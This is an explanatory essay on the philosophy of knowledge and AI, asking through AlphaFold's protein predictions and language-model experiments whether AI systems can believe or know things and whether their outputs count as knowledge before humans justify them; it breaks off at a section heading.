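# Can an AI System Be a Knower? Machine-Generated Ideas, Human Grounds for Belief, and Knowledge

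## What it means to know something, and what the question about AI asks

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, where it comes from and when a person may claim to have it. The epistemology of artificial intelligence studies how far AI systems can contribute to knowledge and understanding. AI raises the old questions in a new setting because some AI systems produce enormous numbers of answers, which people rely on without checking each one. Beisbart's (2026) survey of the field, *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, starts with AlphaFold, a system that Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins.

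### One prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of what it does in a cell depends on that shape. AlphaFold uses the sequence of amino acids to predict the position of the atoms in the folded chain. One of its predictions, public since December 2021, is for a protein of *Plasmodium falciparum*, the parasite that causes the deadliest form of malaria. According to RCSB PDB's *Computed Structure Model of STI1-like Protein* (2021), an entry on the American site of the Protein Data Bank, AlphaFold's confidence in the structure is very high, but there are "no experimental data to verify the accuracy" of it. RCSB PDB's *Computed Structure Model of Erythrocyte Membrane Protein 1, PfEMP1* describes a prediction for a larger protein from the same parasite, with 2,268 amino acids and positions for 17,919 atoms. AlphaFold's confidence in that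 structure is low, and there is again no experiment to compare it with.

Most of AlphaFold's predictions are in the same position. Biologists can determine a structure in the laboratory by X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance or cryo-electron microscopy, but the work is slow and expensive, and for some proteins it is not feasible. The Protein Data Bank, the main archive of such results, held about 170,000 structures in 2020. Version 6 of the AlphaFold Database holds 241,070,489 predicted structures, according to the *AlphaFold Database release notes* from EMBL-EBI, the European institute that runs the database with Google DeepMind. Even ten times the 2020 number of laboratory structures would cover less than one per cent of the predictions.

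There are good reasons to take AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure seriously. AlphaFold won the field's regular competition in 2018, and its successor, AlphaFold 2, did far better in 2020. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI describe its accuracy as regularly "competitive with experiment". Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Researchers also act on the predictions. In drug discovery, as *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* describes, a team may take a structure straight from the AlphaFold database and use other software to design molecules that fit it. The team then tests the molecules in the laboratory but usually doesn't test the structure itself.

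Suppose the prediction for the malaria protein is correct. Who knows that the protein has that shape? The answer depends on what knowing requires. A biologist who downloads the file might know it, although she has done no experiment and cannot say how AlphaFold arrived at the result. AlphaFold's engineers know how they built the system, but most of them have probably never looked at this entry. Perhaps AlphaFold itself knows, or science does, as an institution with archives and shared procedures, or nobody knows yet.

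### Truth, belief and justification

Philosophers write the relevant kind of knowledge as "S knows that p". S is the knower, and p is a proposition, something that can be true or false. Here p is the proposition that the malaria protein has a certain shape. Since no predicted structure is right to the last decimal place, p had better include a margin of error. An analysis of knowledge then tries to fill in what follows "if and only if", and the best-known attempt has three parts:

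S knows that p if and only if

1. p is true,
2. S believes that p, and
3. S is justified in believing that p.

People often call this the traditional analysis, and it is still the usual starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) points out that the name is misleading, since the analysis was spelled out mainly by its twentieth-century critics.

The truth condition excludes false beliefs, however confidently they are held. It does not require that anyone can find out the truth. If a coin lands heads and nobody ever looks, it is still true that it landed heads. Likewise, the malaria protein has its shape whether or not a laboratory ever measures it.

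Belief here means outright belief, or having settled a question. A biologist who thinks the structure is probably right, and treats it as a working guess, does not yet believe it in this sense. Not everyone accepts that knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford described a man, Albert, who answers a history quiz correctly but thinks he is guessing. Albert once learned the dates and has not forgotten them, so Radford held that he knows when Queen Elizabeth died without believing his answer. Others reply that Albert does believe it, tacitly, or that he is too unsure to know. The dispute matters for machines because people often deny that a machine knows anything on the grounds that it has no beliefs.

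Justification separates a well-founded belief from a lucky guess. A belief can be justified even if the believer has never defended it. Most people know that five plus five is ten but would struggle to argue for it. Having good reasons for a belief is also different from believing because of them. In the Stanford article's example, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then concludes that it is dangerous because a black cat crosses her path. She has sufficient reason for her belief but does not hold it for that reason. A biologist could be in the same position if she had read AlphaFold's test results but trusted the structure only because the picture looked impressive. When someone says that people must "have good grounds" for a machine's output, they could mean that people must have good reasons or that they must believe because of those reasons. Knowledge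 seems to require that the person base the belief on good grounds.

Even all three conditions together may not be enough for knowledge. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued this with two short stories. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he has not counted them. Smith's belief is true and he has strong evidence for it, but it is not knowledge. The argument assumes only that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over to whatever the person correctly deduces from it.

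The same thing could happen with a protein. Suppose a labelling error puts another protein's structure under the malaria protein's name, but the two proteins happen to have the same shape. The biologist who reads the entry has a true belief and good reason to hold it, but she is right by accident. Philosophers have proposed many extra conditions to exclude this sort of luck, such as requiring that the belief not be inferred from anything false. No complete analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, but most epistemologists still treat truth, belief and some form of justification as necessary, so the three conditions remain useful as a minimum.

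### What makes a belief justified

Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on what is internal to the believer. In the version that matters most for AI, the believer must be able to become aware of what justifies her belief by reflecting on her experience, memories and reasons. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman defend a related view, that a belief is justified when it is the attitude that best fits the person's evidence, which they take to depend on her mental states. An internalist would ask what the biologist has read or been taught about AlphaFold, since test results she has never heard of cannot justify her belief.

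Externalists hold that facts outside the believer's awareness can help determine whether a belief is justified. Two people could have the same thoughts and apparent evidence, yet only one might be justified, because the other's source is faulty. To an internalist, this seems to give believers credit for something they cannot see. Externalists can answer that people very often know things without being able to say what makes their sources good.

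Reliabilism, the best-known externalist view, holds that a belief is justified when the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman set out the theory in a 1979 paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. David Armstrong had earlier compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth with a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Some philosophers replace justification with reliability in the analysis of knowledge. Fred Dretske thought one advantage of this was that it better accommodates knowledge in animals, which can hardly give reasons. It does not solve Gettier's problem, though, because a generally reliable process can still be right by luck on a particular occasion. Goldman also had mental processes in mind, so if the biologist's belief comes from her eyes, her computer and AlphaFold together, applying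 his theory requires deciding how much of that chain belongs to the process.

### Opacity and understanding

A process is opaque to the people who rely on it when they do not or cannot know the steps that matter. AlphaFold is only partly opaque. Its engineers understand its general design, and the mathematics is open to inspection. During training, the developers gave the system sequences of proteins with known shapes and adjusted its internal numbers until its outputs matched those shapes. But nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular sequence should give a particular structure. Biologists cannot explain it from theory either, because they have no general account of how a sequence determines a fold.

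*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* separates two degrees of opacity. Under weak opacity, a few experts have the relevant knowledge, or people could get it with difficulty. Under strong opacity, no human has it or any way of getting it. The paper takes AlphaFold to be strongly opaque with respect to any principle of folding it may have learned. The system could instead be exploiting regularities that have little to do with how proteins fold in nature.

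Anyone can download a prediction, but opacity prevents people from following how the system reached it. Opacity therefore removes the ground for belief that comes from following an argument step by step, but leaves others, such as a record of past success. Beisbart thinks AlphaFold 2's record is good enough that people seem justified in believing its next prediction, or at least in believing that it will be an excellent approximation. For an internalist, this holds only if the believer is aware of the record. For a reliabilist, opacity doesn't in itself rule out justification, though it can make reliability harder to establish.

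Knowing that something is true also differs from understanding why it is true. Doctors could know that paracetamol reduces fever before anyone knew how, and a biologist might know the malaria protein's shape without knowing why the chain folds that way. Philosophers disagree about what understanding adds. Some reduce it to knowing an explanation. Baggio, in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, thinks this requires too little, because users would count as understanding something even if they barely grasped the explanation a reliable program gave them and simply believed it. If he is right, even an AlphaFold that printed a correct explanation beside every structure would not by itself give its users understanding. Still, an argument that people do not understand why an AI result is true leaves open whether they know that it is true.

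### Four claims in one view

One natural answer to the question about the malaria protein is that nobody knows its shape yet. AlphaFold has made a proposal, and the proposal will become knowledge when human beings have good grounds to believe it. This is the candidate view. It combines four claims:

- The machine does not know. AlphaFold cannot take the place of S in "S knows that p".
- The machine's output is only a candidate. As it comes out of the system it is a proposal and not yet knowledge.
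- Human grounds are necessary. Nothing counts as knowledge unless some human being has good grounds for believing it.
- Human grounds are sufficient, given truth. Once people have good grounds for a true output, they know it.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports the claim that the machine does not know by arguing that generative AI systems have no internal place where a claim could be tested, withdrawn or defended. It also warns that users get finished answers without doing the work of judgement, and that this is harmful even when the answers are accurate. Someone could agree about the machine and still think that a user who accepts an accurate answer knows it.

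Baggio argues for something close to that combination. He rejects the principle that if a hearer knows something solely because a speaker told her, the speaker must know it too. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey had already described a counterexample, in which a creationist teacher rejects evolution but teaches it accurately, so her pupils come to know things that she does not believe. Baggio adds an imaginary diagnostic system that has no beliefs at all. It suggests that a patient has a rare neurological disorder, and his doctors correctly believe the diagnosis because of its output. If the doctors know, then a source without knowledge can give knowledge to its users. But these doctors are experts who review the system's considerations before they believe the result, so the example does not show that users can know without grounds of their own.

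Suppose a student opens the malaria entry and believes it. She has never heard of the prediction competition and could not say why she trusts the database. A reliabilist who counts AlphaFold as part of the process behind her belief can hold that she knows the protein's shape, provided that such predictions are mostly right and her belief is not true merely by luck. An internalist will deny this, however accurate AlphaFold is. They disagree about whether knowledge requires human grounds, though both may agree that AlphaFold itself knows nothing.

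The most demanding part of the candidate view is its claim that nothing is knowledge until a human being has grounds for it. If that is true, then before a human has grounds, the machine does not know and its output is at most a candidate. But human grounds could be unnecessary even if the machine does not know and its output starts as a candidate. The output might become knowledge through a check that no person carries out, as when a small program verifies every step of a formal proof. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* also rejects the need for human grounds, but because it treats scientific knowledge as something that belongs to science as a whole and may be out of every individual's reach. So a proof that AlphaFold has no beliefs would not settle whether knowledge requires human grounds.

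Gettier's case already challenges the claim that human grounds are sufficient, since Smith has good grounds and a true belief but does not know. A defender can repair the claim by adding that the belief must not be true by luck, but must still say how good the grounds have to be. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* objects that a high success rate does not give scientific knowledge of a single case, just as knowing that one lottery ticket in a million wins does not give a person knowledge that her own ticket will lose. The comparison is inexact because every lottery ticket has the same odds, while AlphaFold's output depends on the particular sequence it receives. Still, a person can be almost certain, with excellent reason, and not know, so a defender of the candidate view has to explain why a biologist who relies on AlphaFold's record is better placed than the ticket holder.

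## Whether an AI system can itself meet the conditions for knowing

AlphaFold is an easy case for anyone who thinks that machines know nothing, because nobody can rephrase a question for it, ask what follows from its answer or offer it evidence that the answer is wrong. People can do all of this with a language model, so most of the argument about machine knowledge concerns language models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers turn one into a chatbot such as ChatGPT by training it further on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers.

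The truth condition raises no special problem for language models. If a model outputs "Burundi is to the south of Rwanda", that sentence is true regardless of how the model works internally (leaving aside whether the output counts as an assertion). People disagree about whether a model can meet the belief and justification conditions, and about whether knowing also requires something that the traditional analysis leaves out, such as conscious experience.

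### An early denial

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) denies that language models have beliefs. He imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob thinks it is Burundi. Alice then asks BOT, a simple question-answering system that runs on a language model, and gets the same answer. Shanahan lets her say casually that both of them knew, much as people say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, but he holds that BOT does not really know.

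Shanahan argues separately about the bare model and about the system around it. The bare model is the network with its trained numbers, and it only estimates which words are likely to come next. Someone who gives it the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is in effect asking how human texts tend to continue from there. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, just as "little star" is a good continuation of "Twinkle twinkle". Shanahan thinks it is a category mistake to confuse knowing which word usually follows a phrase with knowing a fact about the Moon. He accepts that a model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does without knowing anything.

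Supposing that a whole system has beliefs is not a category mistake. Shanahan thinks that BOT has none because it cannot check its sentences against the world. On his view, nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can revise them in light of evidence from the world. He does not rule out that a system built on a language model could do this. He imagines one that proposes descriptions of an image, verifies them, perhaps by consulting a person, and learns from its mistakes. He thinks that talk of belief would "perhaps be less problematic" for such a system.

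Philosophers have since attacked the argument about the bare model. Its central step is that a model only predicts tokens because developers train it to predict tokens. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call this the redescription fallacy. It confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Natural selection, for comparison, favours whatever helps organisms to reproduce, yet organisms also see, remember and plan. Later training also adds other goals, such as giving answers that people rate as accurate. Shanahan had already considered this later training and thought it made little difference, because the model still predicts text, in this case the text that raters would prefer.

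The fallacy charge seems right to me only insofar as the fact that a network predicts tokens leaves open whether it has beliefs.

Researchers have to examine trained models to settle that question. The argument about whole systems depends on which system is being considered. BOT could not look anything up, but developers now connect many language models to search tools, databases and other software.

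### What would count as believing

Some of the evidence comes from inside the networks. On the accounts Millière and Buckner survey, an internal state that represents something must carry information about it, and the system must use that information. Researchers can test both conditions. For example, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to read from the network's activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is there. To test whether the network uses it, they erase it and check whether the network starts making verb agreement errors. A representation must also be capable of being wrong, so most theories add a history of evolution or training that gives the state the function of tracking one thing rather than another.

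The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered its record of one square, its next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. Later work suggests that the network relies on many local rules, some of which conflict, and has no single consistent representation of the board.

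Believing that something is true takes more than tracking the state of a game board. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for a belief-like state in a language model. The state should track the truth, be logically consistent with the model's other such states, be detectable by the same method across different subjects, and be used by the model to produce its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein also tested probes that other researchers had taken to show whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on, probably because they had picked up a surface feature shared by the true statements in the training set. This result counts against the probes, but it does not show that the model lacks such a representation, since a poor probe could miss it.

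Other researchers look for beliefs in behaviour. If a model believes something, its answers should be consistent when it is asked about it in different ways. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, includes a check of this kind, and larger models pass it more often. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' degrees of belief rarely fit together exactly, but that small adjustments are usually enough to make them coherent. People's degrees of belief don't fit together exactly either, so it would be strange to require this of a believer.

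Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran the most direct test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models yes-or-no questions whose answers were uncertain: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher on average. They asked for 16 different outputs for each of 500 cases in each domain. Some outputs were probabilities, and others were decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at stated odds.

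They then tried to account for all 16 outputs with one number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a decision with two options, the formula is

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*),

where *a* = 1 means that the model takes the action and logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). For each prompt, α and β fix how high *z* must be before the model tends to act, and how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. The simplicity of the formula matters, because with a flexible enough formula a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

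Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, their predictions ranked pairs of outputs correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the predictions also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formula on two domains and applied it to the third.

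Interpretationists hold that having beliefs is just behaving in ways that can be predicted well by attributing rational beliefs, so they can take this as evidence that the models have beliefs. One objection is that a kidney-risk calculator with 16 displays would pass the kidney part of the test perfectly, since one number would drive every display, yet few people would say that it believes anything. An interpretationist can reply that the range of a system's behaviour matters, and that the calculator could not go on to play Werewolf. This will not persuade someone who thinks that belief requires the right inner states, however wide the range of behaviour.

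The traditional analysis also requires outright belief, not just a degree of belief. A model with *z* at 0.7 for a patient's kidney disease does not outright believe that the patient has it, and neither does a doctor who thinks the disease 70 per cent likely. A model could have orderly degrees of belief and still know nothing about the matters it is unsure of. But a model's answers hardly vary on many of the facts people ask about, such as the location of Burundi.

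Even if there is a belief, it isn't obvious whose it is. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then split the conversation into branches and measured the belief in each. They found that beliefs change meaningfully during reasoning. Two conversations with the same model might therefore support different beliefs about the same patient. In "S knows that p", S could be the trained network, which is one file that runs in many places, or a single conversation, which ends when the user closes it.

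Shanahan's own condition was that a believer must respond to evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, against the standards of Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of probability. On this view, evidence *E* supports a hypothesis *H* if and only if

P(*H* | *E*, θ) > P(*H* | θ),

where θ is background information. In words, *H* is more probable given the evidence than without it. Evidence against *H* should lower the probability, and irrelevant information should leave it unchanged.

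Good evidence had the right effect on GPT-3.5. On a set of science questions, its average stated confidence rose from 0.851 to 0.943 when the prompt included a helpful passage, and its accuracy rose from 67 to 84 per cent. But an irrelevant passage lowered its confidence to 0.714. On school arithmetic problems, misleading explanations raised its confidence from 0.74 to 0.931 while its accuracy fell from 7.8 to 2.3 per cent. These figures measure the model's confidence in whichever answer it gives, so the arithmetic result is less damning than it looks. A model that adopts a wrong answer from a misleading explanation has responded to evidence, although it has given that evidence far too much weight.

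Kim and colleagues also gave the models explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. With these, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the science questions rose to 85 per cent, about as much as with good evidence. Its stated confidence stayed near its level without evidence, which may mean it detected that the explanations were poor, though other measures of confidence rose slightly. These models did respond to evidence, but unevenly. That makes Shanahan's description of BOT out of date, but it doesn't settle how well a model must respond to evidence before it counts as revising a belief.

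### Five definitions and a platypus

Whether a model knows anything depends greatly on how demanding a test of belief should be. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) restates five definitions of knowledge from philosophy for language models and tests them on the sentence "Platypuses are mammals", using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta.

| Definition | What it requires of a model | Does Llama-3 know that platypuses are mammals? |
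|---|---|---|
| True belief | The sentence is true. The model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it. | No |
| Justified true belief | The sentence is true, the model is confident of it, and there is a rationale for it. | Yes |
| Knowledge as basic | The sentence is in the model's "knowledge bank". | Yes, if being able to state it is enough |
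| Intellectual virtue | The sentence is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth. | Undecided |
| Predictive accuracy | The model probably has true beliefs both about the sentence and about relevant matters that follow from it. | Yes |

The true-belief definition comes from Crispin Sartwell, who thought that knowledge needs no justification as long as the standard for belief is demanding enough. In his view, a lucky guess is not knowledge because a guess is not a belief. Llama-3 answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and platypuses do. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so Fierro and colleagues concluded that the model did not know that platypuses are mammals.

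That verdict is too harsh. "Mammals do not lay eggs" is an ordinary generalisation with exceptions, like "birds fly", and many people who know that platypuses are mammals would say it. The contradiction appears only if the sentence means that no mammal at all lays eggs. The formal definition is even harsher, because it requires a believer to believe everything that follows logically from a belief. Nobody believes all the consequences of the axioms of arithmetic, so under this definition nobody would know the axioms either. Since people cannot meet this condition, it gives no reason to treat machines differently from people.

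When asked for a step-by-step explanation, Llama-3 listed the features of mammals, matched them to the platypus and added that platypuses are mammals even though they lack some of the usual features. Fierro and colleagues, who ran the test, accepted this as a justification. The explanation suggests that the model could handle the exception, but it doesn't show that the model gave its original answer because of those features. A person who believes something for a bad reason can also give a good reason when asked to explain the belief.

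The remaining definitions are harder to apply. Linda Zagzebski defined knowledge through intellectual virtue partly to deal with Gettier's lucky believers. On her definition, the believer must reach the truth because she was aiming at it in the right way. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing a model's answer to its training data and checking whether the model can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, but they did not do this for the platypus example. The definition of knowledge as basic is a loose version of Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge cannot be broken down into belief plus something else. His view is quite different from holding that a knower has a store of sentences. The predictive definition draws on J. L. Austin's approach, which is easier to satisfy. Llama-3 passes because its generalisation about eggs is true of most mammals.

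Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about half called themselves philosophers and 36 per cent computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular with philosophers, 62 per cent of whom agreed with it, as did 57 per cent of computer scientists. Justified true belief had the agreement of 47 per cent of philosophers and 57 per cent of computer scientists. The groups differed on true belief without justification, with 52 per cent of computer scientists agreeing and 49 per cent of philosophers disagreeing. The definition of knowledge as basic drew the most disagreement, from 84 per cent of philosophers and 57 per cent of computer scientists.

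Philosophers and computer scientists disagreed more sharply about the models themselves. When asked whether language models know things now, 54 per cent of philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes, compared with 31 per cent and 34 per cent of computer scientists. More computer scientists (55 per cent) than philosophers (24 per cent) said such models could know things in theory. These opinions date from 2024 and concern the models of that time. There were around 50 philosophers and 40 computer scientists, so one person's answer changes a figure by two points or more. Only 22 per cent of philosophers and 7 per cent of computer scientists ruled out non-human knowledge in general, though the question did not specify whether "non-human" meant an animal or a machine. So most of the philosophers who denied that current models know anything probably had a more specific failing in mind.

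### Knowing without believing

Radford's case of Albert, who gives the right date while thinking he is guessing, offers a different way to defend machine knowledge. If Albert knows the date without believing it, showing that language models have no beliefs is not enough to show that they know nothing. A model that learned a date in training and gives it when asked has done roughly what Albert did.

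The comparison is weaker than it seems. Albert has many other beliefs and presumably believed the date when he learned it, whereas a model without beliefs would never have believed anything. Radford's critics can also reply that Albert tacitly believes the date, or that he is too unsure to know it. If he tacitly believes it, his case does not show that someone can know something without believing it. But tacit belief seems to be little more than stored information that guides his answers, and a language model may have that as well. If he is too unsure to know the date, his case does not support attributing knowledge to a hesitant model, but it also gives no reason to deny knowledge to a confident one.

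Céline Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) uses the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge to work out what stored information would have to be like to count as knowledge. Older AI systems often had explicit knowledge, meaning that a programmer could open a database and find the statement "Paris is the capital of France". At the other extreme, a system may only behave as if it followed a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats from dogs might be using the ears or the pupils, and its answers alone may not reveal which. Tacit knowledge lies between the two. A programmer cannot simply read it off, but a structure inside the system causes the behaviour.

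Davies set three conditions. Budding explains them with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must stand for something. Here they are sentences about places.
- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs that concern the same fact must go through a common mechanism. One part of the network should be at work in every sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail.
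- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs that concern the same fact must share some property that leads the network to treat them alike.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the condition of syntactic structure. They represent the word "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two representations share no exact property. Budding replies that the property need not be identical. A language model turns words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. If that similarity is enough to send related sentences through the same mechanism, she argues, it can play the role that Davies gave to an identical property.

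Her evidence for a common mechanism comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues on an early language model, GPT-J. They first disrupted the network's activity so it could no longer complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Then they restored the activity piece by piece until the right answer came back, which pointed to particular layers in the middle of the network. Next they changed the stored association, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to rewordings of the question and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. A network that had memorised separate sentences would have changed its answer only for the edited sentence.

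Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Edits sometimes fail to spread, and sometimes they disturb other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere in the network could work about as well, so the method may not show where a fact is stored. Budding also sets aside the question of whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge, since a system might have tacit knowledge without beliefs or concepts.

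A more basic reason for doubt is that, on Davies's conditions, the network would have tacit knowledge of something false, which no one can know. After the edit, it has the same kind of structure as before, and the structure has the same kind of influence on its answers, but it now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Tacit knowledge in this sense explains why a model gives its answers, and it may be part of believing something, but it doesn't provide the truth and justification that knowledge also requires.

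The philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim draw a different distinction in *From Task Structures to World Models* (2024). They grant that language models have instrumental knowledge, which a system gains by using next-word prediction as a tool. Humans also have worldly knowledge, which draws on structured mental models of what things in the world are like and how they behave. Paul and Yildirim think a language model may recover some of that structure, to the extent that its tasks justify the resources required. On this view, Othello-GPT would be a partial success, because tracking the board helps to predict legal moves but the task apparently did not require a consistent picture of the game.

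### Experience

Many people deny that machines know things because they think machines lack consciousness. They might say that a language model can produce the sentence "the sky is blue" but has no experience of seeing the sky or being sure of its colour. *Can AI Know?* (2024) replies that the traditional analysis of knowledge doesn't require conscious experience. It requires only truth, belief, justification and whatever excludes Gettier's cases. Anyone who accepts this analysis must also accept that a system without any experience could have knowledge. The paper compares AI to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that lack experience.

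An opponent therefore has to change the analysis. She could add experience as a separate condition, or argue that the existing conditions already require it, because only a conscious being can believe something or because justification must ultimately rest on experience. Internalism partly supports her, since on that view experience is among the things that can justify a belief.

Requiring consciousness for knowledge has trouble with ordinary cases, since a woman in dreamless sleep still knows her date of birth. A defender of the requirement can answer that she would be able to bring the date to mind if she woke, so knowledge requires only that a being can be conscious of what it knows. This version allows for the sleeper and still excludes a system that is never conscious, but it needs an argument. Consciousness clearly matters to whether a being can suffer, but it is much less clear why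 a correct, well-founded and stable answer about Burundi should not count as knowledge without it.

If knowledge required conscious experience, it would also be very hard to find out whether a machine knows anything. Disputes about whether a possibly conscious system knows where Burundi is would have to wait for a theory of consciousness. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some think consciousness depends on a living body. Others think a machine could be conscious in principle, but that these models lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops that maintain an internal state. But in a survey of American adults, 67 per cent attributed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that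 we do not know whether AI systems are conscious, and that we will not know before companies have made thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is in dispute.

### Giving reasons

A critic can leave consciousness aside and say that a knower must be able to give reasons. Wilfrid Sellars made the classic statement of this view in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), where he argued that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and can be expected to do so. His follower Robert Brandom used the example of a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but it doesn't know that the thing is red, because it doesn't grasp what follows from that or what would count against it.

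AlphaFold is in the parrot's position, as far as its users can tell, but a language model is not so clearly in it. When asked why platypuses are mammals, a language model will give reasons. It can also draw out consequences, consider an objection and withdraw the claim. If being able to justify a claim means giving good justifications when asked, then current models can often do it.

But a knower should also hold the belief because of the reasons, and Ingrid, with her black cat, did not. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but that text may not be an accurate record of how they arrived at the answer.

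When a person writes out a proof, each step is the starting point for the next. Research that Millière and Buckner describe suggests that a model's written reasoning need not work this way. The validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and researchers have even improved models' results by training them on invalid or nonsensical reasoning. But writing out steps does help models solve problems that they could not solve in one go. The written steps therefore help produce the answer, though their content may be a poor guide to how they help.

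People are not always a good guide to their own reasons either. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but they explained their choice by its quality. If unreliable explanations ruled out knowledge, some human knowledge would not count as knowledge. But the evidence does rule out inferring a justified belief from a good explanation, as Fierro and colleagues did with the platypus. A model's explanation may show that there are good reasons for an answer, which a reader can check. Showing that the model believes the answer for those reasons takes further evidence, such as an experiment in which researchers change the reason and see whether the answer changes.

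Sellars's standard also seems to exclude animals and small children, who know where their food is but cannot justify anything. Ernest Sosa avoids this by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. Animal knowledge is a true belief that comes from the believer's own competence, such as good eyesight or memory, with little or no reflection, and Sosa treats it as a success that is to the believer's credit. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to understand how she formed the belief and why that method is reliable. A dog can have animal knowledge that its owner is at the door. The owner has reflective knowledge that her neighbour is outside when she recognises his voice and knows that she is good at recognising it.

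A language model that reliably gives the location of Burundi is a plausible candidate for animal knowledge, if it has beliefs at all. The evidence for reflective knowledge is much patchier. A small part of reflective knowledge would be a sense of when to trust oneself. Kim and colleagues report that on 200 trivia questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 0.915 and it got 94 per cent right. On school arithmetic problems, with no explanation to help it, its confidence was 0.924 and it got 24 per cent right. Its stated confidence therefore did not distinguish the task it did well from the one it did badly. Newer models may do better, but matching confidence to accuracy would still fall short of understanding why one's answers are reliable. AlphaFold, for example, already attaches a confidence score to every structure it predicts, but that score is itself another prediction from the same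 system.

Someone who says that machines do not know could therefore mean that they lack reflective knowledge. This is easier to defend than the claim that they have no knowledge at all, but people can lack reflective knowledge too. The student who believes the malaria entry without having heard of AlphaFold's record has no reflective knowledge of the protein's shape, and neither does anyone else who trusts a source with no idea why it is reliable.

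## The view that AI produces candidates and people justify them

The candidate view doesn't require a theory of machine minds. Whatever happens inside AlphaFold or a language model, its outputs could be like a scientist's hunches, which prove nothing until somebody tests them. Defenders of this view draw on a distinction in the philosophy of science between discovery (how an idea arises) and justification (how people show that it is credible).

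### Kekulé's dream

The nineteenth-century German chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake eating its tail. The dream may explain where he got the idea, but it is no evidence that benzene is a ring. Chemists accept the ring because of experiments and observations, which would support it equally well if Kekulé had got the idea from a colleague.

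Philosophers usually trace the distinction between discovery and justification to Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938) and Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. Those working in this tradition left discovery to psychologists and historians. They thought their own job was to work out how well the evidence supports a claim, however the scientist arrived at it. Ronald Giere has suggested that Reichenbach also had a personal motive. If a theory's origin has no bearing on its truth, nobody can justifiably dismiss relativity as "Jewish science" because Einstein proposed it.

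The distinction between discovery and justification applies whether a person or a machine does the justifying. If a robot had carried out the experiments on benzene, they would still belong to justification and the dream to discovery. The candidate view adds the claim that machines produce the candidates and people justify them.

### "The computer said so"

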